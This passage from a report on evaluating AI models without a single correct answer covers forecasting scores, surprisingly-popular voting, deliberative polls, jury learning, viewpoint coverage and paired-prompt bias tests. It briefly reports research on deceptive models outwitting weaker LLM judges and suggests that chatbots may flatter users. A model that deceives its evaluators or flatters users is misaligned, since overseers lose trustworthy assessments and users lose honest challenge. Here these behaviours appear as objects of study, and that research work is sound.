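A single outcome is weak evidence, however. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and that AI solved one in September. That forecast gets a score of 0.90, but events that deserve a 5% forecast should still happen one time in 20. Alexander's better evidence that the forecasters were wrong is that they have underestimated AI progress every year.

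Small differences in skill take many questions to detect. If each event is 70% likely, a forecaster who says 70% will score only 0.01 better on average than one who says 60%. That gap would equal the margin of error at about 320 independent questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a similar result from a direct contest. Ten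 professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the margin was not statistically significant.

A score needs a baseline even when real outcomes are the standard. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that a program copying this price would have outscored 442 forecasters, and that no forecaster beat the price once the analysis allowed for the number tested.

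The rule for deciding what happened can also depend on opinion. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) quotes a question on whether a costly infrastructure disaster would be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. The answer depends on whom people blame, and they may be wrong.

The main drawback of this method is the wait for outcomes. A system must wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard, which is a practical delay, but nobody can score a forecast about AI and productivity over the next 20 years in time to choose a model today. Many contested questions never resolve. The table shows four questions about the same invented policy.

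| Question | Can events settle it? |
|---|---|
| Will the murder rate fall next year? | Yes, when the statistics come out |
| If the government bans handguns, will the murder rate fall in the following year? | Only if the ban passes |
| Would the ban itself cause the fall? | Not directly, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without the ban |
| Would saving those lives justify the ban? | No, because the answer also depends on how much weight to give to gun owners' freedom |

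People who argue about policy mostly care about the last two. Alexander describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to study causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a country. This lets them check causal forecasts against actual results, though a model that understands cause and effect in a game may not understand it in an economy. About a year earlier, the institute had tested models on conditional questions, like the one in the second row, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

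### Letting an informed minority win

For many questions of fact, some people in the crowd know the answer but are outvoted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find their answer. Everyone answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

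The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. The table compares this question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. All the percentages are invented.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
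|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 60% | 60% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 85% | 55% |
| Share of yes votes predicted by those who say no | 70% | 40% |
| Average prediction | 79% | 49% |
| Majority answer | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The average predicted "yes" vote for Philadelphia is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%. Only 60% actually say yes, so "yes" is less popular than people expected and "no" wins with 40% of the vote. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that many others will choose Philadelphia, so they predict a lot of yes votes. People who think Philadelphia is the capital don't realize that the question is misleading, and they predict even more.

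The rule works because people's predictions of the vote fall between two possible results. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes given that it isn't. Anyone unsure which is true will predict a figure between the two, so the real figure of 60% is lower than the predictions. That is how we can tell that Philadelphia isn't the capital. You can't tell this from the votes alone, as the first row of the table shows. Prelec and colleagues prove that adding people's confidence in their own answers isn't always enough either.

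In a test on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and skin lesions that dermatologists diagnosed, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. If a majority vote got 14 out of 100 items wrong, a reduction of that size would leave 11 wrong.

The benefit varied a lot between tasks. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, which was the only task tested with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. On 81% of the general-knowledge items, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority. This is a concern for AI evaluators, who often use the same kind of workers. An annotator who finds the prediction too hard and writes "50%" does little harm but adds little information.

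Results for future events are weaker. In the elections that Rutchick and colleagues studied, the rule was right on 83% of races when applied only to the people who did best on the quiz, compared with 80% for a majority vote of the same people. Among the self-declared experts, it was right on 72%. When students predicted American football games, the rule was right 51% of the time and majority voting 54%. The rule needs some voters who know more than the rest, and without them its answers may reflect noise.

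The rule may offer no advantage when the voters are language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) show that it does no better than majority voting in their setting. They attribute this to models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct.

### Paying people to be honest

Someone who wants a particular answer to win could predict that few people will choose it, which would make its actual support look surprisingly high. The Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme Prelec introduced in 2004, discourages this. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more popular than predicted. The points for an answer are based on the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" would earn about log(40/21) = 0.64 and "yes" about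 log(60/79) = −0.28. In theory, if everyone else is honest, a respondent can expect to earn the most by being honest too.

Both methods assume that respondents share a common prior, meaning that they agree on how likely each answer was to begin with and on how people would vote if it were true. Respondents differ only in the evidence they have seen since. Both methods also need enough respondents for the vote shares to be stable. With the usual five annotators, the predictions would be noisy as well as the votes. An evaluator using either method has to ask one more question per item and usually recruit many more people.

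Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call the common prior an unrealistic assumption and the biggest barrier to using such methods. They adapted a related method, peer prediction, to score language models without an answer key. A model earns points when its answer helps a second model predict what other models will say. The second model can be much weaker than the models being scored. Peer prediction worked against deceptive models more than 100 times the second model's size, while an ordinary LLM judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

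Qiu and colleagues also prove that a large and varied pool of models can make up for limited differences in their priors. Models that learned the same mistake could still help predict one another's answers, so an evaluator would want to check some of the high-scoring answers against a known standard.

Neither voting method requires anyone to discover the truth later. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* presents this as a big advantage over prediction markets and suggests that the rule could be applied to almost any topic, even the morality of abortion. But the rule's verdict could change without anyone learning anything about abortion. Suppose 45% of people consider abortion wrong, but the average prediction is 38%. The rule would declare abortion wrong. If a well-publicised poll corrected people's predictions the next day, that verdict could change.

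The weak point is the assumption of a common prior. On the Philadelphia question, people in the minority usually know something that the majority doesn't, and most of the majority would change their answer if they heard it. On abortion, each side already knows the other's main arguments, and an opinion may be surprisingly popular only because its supporters keep quiet. Crime would be a much better test of the rule, because people who know that crime is falling probably also know that most people think it is rising. Gallup asked people only for their own view, so its results can't show whether the rule would have worked.

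### Deliberative polls

An ordinary poll includes many people who have never thought about the question. James Fishkin, a political scientist, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to study an issue. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the procedure:

1. Pollsters question a random, representative sample of citizens.
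2. The participants receive briefing materials that experts have checked for balance.
3. They discuss the issue in small groups and put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. The pollsters ask the original questions again.

Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 0.31 points smaller after deliberation than before. Opinions overall also became slightly less spread out.

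A smaller gap after deliberation could mean that people rethought their views individually or that everyone moved in response to the same briefing. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should also check whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the people who disagreed most at the start still disagree most at the end.

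Hewitt and colleagues used the deliberative polls as a reference standard for how AI models influence people. They had 4,088 Americans state their views on some of the same proposals, talk to one of six models and state their views again. A quarter talked to the model about travel instead of the proposals. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations about the issue, but there was no sign of this after conversations about travel.

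This is reasonable evidence that the models and the polls tended to influence people in the same direction. Unlike the polls, however, talking to a model did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered users where a human opponent would have challenged them, but they did not test this explanation.

Deliberative polls have also begun to inform AI policy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, which regulates algorithms used to make decisions about people. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups. If these were simple random samples of an evenly divided public, the margins of error would be about ±7 points for the national sample and ±14 points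 for the Colorado sample. The lab also runs a forum with AI companies, including Meta, and the forum's 2026 round covers AI agents.

The numbers are small because organisers have to recruit people who will give up their time, write and check the briefing materials, and find experts from each side. The results can also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on immigration, among others, because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the poll.

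### Informed opinion and true opinion

One claim supporters can make for deliberation is that it informs people's opinions. This has good support, since participants in several deliberative polls measurably gained knowledge. The results are therefore a better guide than an ordinary poll to what people would want if they understood a policy. That may be what an AI company should measure when deciding how a chatbot should behave by default.

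A change of opinion after deliberation can't establish the other claim, that deliberation leads people to the truth. Suppose a deliberative poll gave participants official statistics showing that crime had fallen, and most of them then said it had. They would be right, but their answer would have come from the statistics, which an evaluator could have used directly to write the answer key. If the briefing had contained an error, the discussion might have spread it to everyone. Discussion also makes people's judgments less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

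On questions of value, there are no official statistics to put in the briefing. People who have heard the other side's best arguments have probably judged more carefully, and other citizens may have more reason to respect their judgment. Those who deliberate can still end up divided, or agree on something that later generations reject.

An evaluator also has to decide which opinions the model should match. A model meant to predict the next ordinary poll should match people's current opinions, including those of people who have barely thought about the question, so scoring it against a deliberative poll would penalise accurate predictions.

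Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match their benchmark. A model might move people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll because it gave them better information than the poll's briefing did, and marking the model down would then be a mistake. They recommend investigating what caused each large difference.

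## Evaluating without a single correct answer

A panel of experts or a deliberative poll still produces one answer to score a model against. On abortion or gun control, people who reject that answer will also reject the score. An evaluator can instead state whose judgment it relies on, count the viewpoints in a response, compare a model's responses to opposite requests, or check them against written rules. These methods don't require a single correct answer, but each can give a high score to a bad response.

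### Naming the jury

Response sets and measures that compare whole distributions of votes show how much people disagree, but a content moderator still has to decide whose view prevails. A majority label leaves that to whoever happened to do the labelling. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the evaluator choose. They used 107,620 online comments that five people each had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), along with details such as the annotators' gender, race and politics. The method has four steps:

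1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet.
2. The evaluator describes who should fill the 12 seats on a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws 100 random juries that fit the description and averages the predicted ratings on each one.
4. The median of those averages decides the verdict. A rating of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose the comment is "typical woman driver", and the predicted ratings average 0.8 among men and 1.5 among women. These numbers are invented.

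| Jury | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nine men, three women | 0.98 | Not toxic |
| Eight men, four women | 1.03 | Toxic |
| Six men, six women | 1.15 | Toxic |

A moderation model that leaves the comment up is right according to the first jury and wrong according to the other two, although no annotator has changed their mind. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which in this case is a change to one seat. If changing one seat would reverse many of the verdicts in a test, the evaluator should report scores for several juries.

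Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. Non-white people's share of the jury seats was 2.9 times their share of the original annotators. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on an average of 13.6% of comments, and these comments tended to be more divisive than the rest. The choice of jurors may not explain the whole difference, because the standard classifier was a separate, less accurate model. Some verdicts might have differed even with a jury that matched the original annotators.

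The main weakness is that a model predicts the jurors' ratings, and the real people never see the comment. The predictions missed individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for the standard classifier. Errors in different directions mostly cancel out across 12 jurors, but a mistake about a whole group doesn't. The risk of such a mistake is greatest for small groups, because the model has to rely more on other people's ratings. The test data included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example. Before reporting what a group thinks, an evaluator should have some of its members rate a sample of the comments.

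Naming the jurors also doesn't make their judgments right. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can object.

### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

Someone who asks a chatbot about gun laws may want to know the main positions more than which one a panel of raters would choose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model "Overton-pluralistic" if it outputs the whole range of reasonable responses. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of views that are acceptable in public debate.

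Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a measure, the OvertonScore. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three of 60 questions, wrote down their own view, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. They also rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each one represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, and

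$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints the answer covers}}{\text{all viewpoints found on the question}}$$

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all the questions.

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants and would give this answer 0.66.

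The eight models, all now outdated, scored between 0.35 and 0.42 after adjustment for question difficulty. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight covered it would raise the score to only 0.69.

The low scores partly reflect how finely the method divides people. About 60 people answered each question, and they formed seven or eight groups on average. The largest group had about half the people, and the others had roughly four each. The mixed position on guns would have had about three supporters, so one person's rating could decide whether an answer covered it. Yet that position counts as much in the unweighted score as the view held by 61%. Weighting groups by size solves this problem but reduces the penalty for ignoring minorities. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

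Coverage is also different from neutrality. Two large camps could both give an answer the highest possible approval even if it left out four smaller ones. On 15 questions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used to measure perceived slant, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance.

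A more basic objection to coverage is that a model can raise it by listing more views, whether or not anyone holds them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair coverage with the share of an answer's views that people support. They call this share "validity", but this report calls it "precision" to avoid confusion with the validity of a measurement. If people hold six views on gun laws, an answer that gives two of them has a coverage of 0.33 and a precision of 1. An answer that gives all six and adds six that nobody holds has a coverage of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

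To calculate precision, the evaluator has to merge different wordings of the same view. Language models are unreliable at this. On *PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark built from arguments on 100 controversial topics, they tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints.

The objection is weaker against the OvertonScore itself, because participants rate the whole answer, and someone whose view gets one line in a list of 12 may not feel well represented. Still, the formula has no penalty for including a view that is false or that nobody supports.

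Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a definition under which an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. By the second test, "crime is rising" was a reasonable answer in October 2024, when most Americans mistakenly believed it. An evaluator who applied this test to questions of fact would reward models for repeating popular mistakes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing questions about values.

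Repeating the survey for every new model would be slow and expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. However, each comparison replaced the human ratings for only one model and kept them for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from seventh place to first. The models' scores are close together, so small differences in score can change the ranks a lot. Even so, a developer who relied on the predictions would have picked a model that the participants placed near the bottom.

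Other evaluators have changed the method. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which takes its list of opinions from natural crowd discussions and has a language model judge which ones an answer expresses. This saves the cost of a survey, but the people who hold a view no longer decide whether the answer represents it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training models to give a wider range of views and scoring them on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions with a modified judge prompt. The new prompt may suit the new style of answer, but the scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

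### Making the same request from opposite sides

An evaluator can also check whether a model gives both sides equal help, without deciding which views an answer should contain. With paired prompts, the evaluator makes the same kind of request for two opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for the Republican approach to healthcare and another for the Democratic one, and compares the responses.

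Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Because each pair gets its own score, opposite slants on two issues can't cancel out, as they can in an average of political positions. In November 2025, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

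Differences between companies are harder to interpret because Anthropic ran its own models with their usual standing instructions, which ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

The grades were fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But the two models sometimes applied different standards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 passed some pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude failed them because the user had not received the help they asked for. The two models' results differed most for Llama 4.

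A model can treat both sides alike and still be wrong. Suppose one user asks for an article arguing that US crime rose in 2024, and another asks for one arguing that it fell. A model that writes two equally detailed articles, inventing figures to show the rise, would score well on even-handedness. A model that cites the FBI's figures to show the fall, and tells the first user that the evidence points the other way, would probably score worse because its replies differ in depth and strength of evidence.

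This could affect real scores, because Anthropic's prompts include requests to describe the research behind a position and evaluate the evidence for it. On some topics, an honest reply to one side will be shorter. Paired prompts work best when both requests depend mainly on values, or when the evidence is about equally strong on each side.

### Written criteria

To mark down the invented figures, the evaluator needs a rule about accuracy as well as one about equal treatment. A rubric is a list of such rules, often with points attached. In MoReBench (2025), for example, philosophers supplied criteria for judging how a model reasons about moral dilemmas.

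Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who seems to be padding their expenses. A rubric might give one point for considering an innocent explanation, one for suggesting a way to check the facts, and one for weighing the harm to the colleague against the harm to everyone else. A reply that advises reporting the colleague and one that advises talking to them first could both get full marks, which would be impossible with a single correct answer.

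The rubric can still miss what matters. A reply might mention all three considerations but weigh them badly, or get no credit for raising an important fourth that the rubric's writers had not thought of. Philosophers from different schools would also write different rubrics. But a critic can read a rubric and say which item is wrong or missing, which is much harder to do with a label.

Before writing a rubric for neutrality, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a neutral answer. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that nothing can be completely neutral, because a moderate view is a political position and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, four of which apply to a single answer. The table shows how each of these four might apply to a question about whether the government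 should spend more on schools.

| Approach | Possible reply | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss that" | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The ages at which children attend school | The reply may be useless, and the choice of facts can suggest an opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | The main arguments on each side | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look as credible as strong ones |
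| Output transparency | A case for more spending, with a label saying that it is one-sided | The label doesn't remove the bias |

The other four apply to whole systems. Developers could give every user the same answer, match each user's politics, disclose a system's bias, or offer many systems with different biases.

These approaches conflict. A model can't give everyone the same answer and also match each user's politics. A model that refused every political question would treat all users alike but would probably get an OvertonScore close to zero. Fisher and colleagues make a good case that no answer is neutral by every standard, but an evaluator can still choose one standard, state it and measure how closely a model meets it.

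*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared Wikipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians with those in Grokipedia, which xAI's model Grok writes. Four language models rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The prompt defined neutrality in eight parts, such as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion and not stating seriously contested claims as facts. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four models' ratings, including Grok's, showed more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

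The definition was based on Wikipedia's own neutrality policy, so it could have favoured Wikipedia. To check, Vlahos and colleagues removed it from the prompt and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, which shows that the wording of the definition had little effect. The judges could still be biased towards Wikipedia's idea of neutrality, because they may have learned it in training and applied it without being told to.

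Using the same definition, DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The audit is therefore much better evidence about which encyclopedia is more neutral than about how many articles in each are biased. Where the rules leave room for interpretation, a judge model's ratings may reflect its own leanings. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models acting as judges often took firm positions on questions without a consensus, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections.

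With written criteria, people can still disagree, but they disagree about rules they can inspect rather than about labels. Under the audit's definition, a text should present viewpoints in proportion and avoid exaggerating fringe ones, while the unweighted OvertonScore gives every viewpoint equal credit. An article that devoted half its length to a view held by 5% of people would break the first rule but could score well on the second, and readers can debate which rule suits an encyclopedia.

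### Checking a measure without a trusted key

Evaluators normally test an automated grader by comparing its labels with human ones. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a working paper for the Federal Reserve Board, proposes a test for cases where the human labels are unreliable too. If a label captures what a text is about, a model should be able to use it to write a similar text.

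Suppose a model labels a news story "negative". The evaluator asks a model to write many negative passages on the same subject, converts all the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates the average similarity to the original:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(y, \hat{y}_i)$$

Here *y* is the original text, and the *ŷ* are the *N* new ones. To find out how much similarity to expect, the evaluator repeats the calculation with newly generated passages in place of the original. The label fails if the original's score is in the lowest 5% of these results.

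The model must also pass two preliminary tests. It should label at least 90% of its own negative passages as negative, and the passages it writes for different labels must differ enough in meaning. Without the second test, a wrong label could look right if the model wrote much the same text for every label.

The preliminary tests can reveal a bad set of labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed these tests on five financial texts with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". When Hansen added "mostly positive" and "mostly negative", the model labelled two of the texts "mostly negative". But when it wrote new passages to fit that label, it labelled them "mostly negative" only 5% to 7% of the time. An evaluator could therefore discover without human labels that the finer scale doesn't work.

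Hansen also applied the method to financial news sentences that people had already labelled. Where the human annotators had agreed, the model's labels passed the test for 82% of sentences and matched the human labels for 92%. Where the annotators had disagreed, the figures were 68% and 65%. None of these figures is a true accuracy rate, since the human labels and the test can both be wrong.

Hansen identifies one error that the method can't detect. If a model read positive texts as negative and vice versa, and made the opposite mistake when writing, the errors would cancel out and the model would pass every test. Hansen considers this highly unlikely.

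A more ordinary misunderstanding could also pass the test. Imagine a model that takes "Nice work, genius" literally and labels it friendly. When asked for friendly comments, it writes "Great job, you're brilliant", which is worded much like the original. It labels its own comments friendly, and they look nothing like the insults it writes. Hansen argues that a model should be able to write what it can recognise because it uses the same network for both tasks. For the same reason, we should expect it to make the same mistake in both. The test is good at finding labels that a model can't use consistently, but an evaluator needs other evidence that the model understands the concept. The test is also unsuitable for labels such as hate speech if the model refuses to write examples.

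One way to check a score is to use cases where the evaluator knows how it should change. Stray and colleagues included answers that deliberately argued for one side, and the gap in approval between the two sides was large, as it should be for a measure of neutrality. To test a coverage score, an evaluator can delete one viewpoint from an answer and check that the score falls. To test paired prompts, the evaluator can cut one reply to a few bullet points, which should lower the score, and then add the same false statistic to both replies. If the false statistic doesn't change the score, the evaluator needs a separate test of accuracy.
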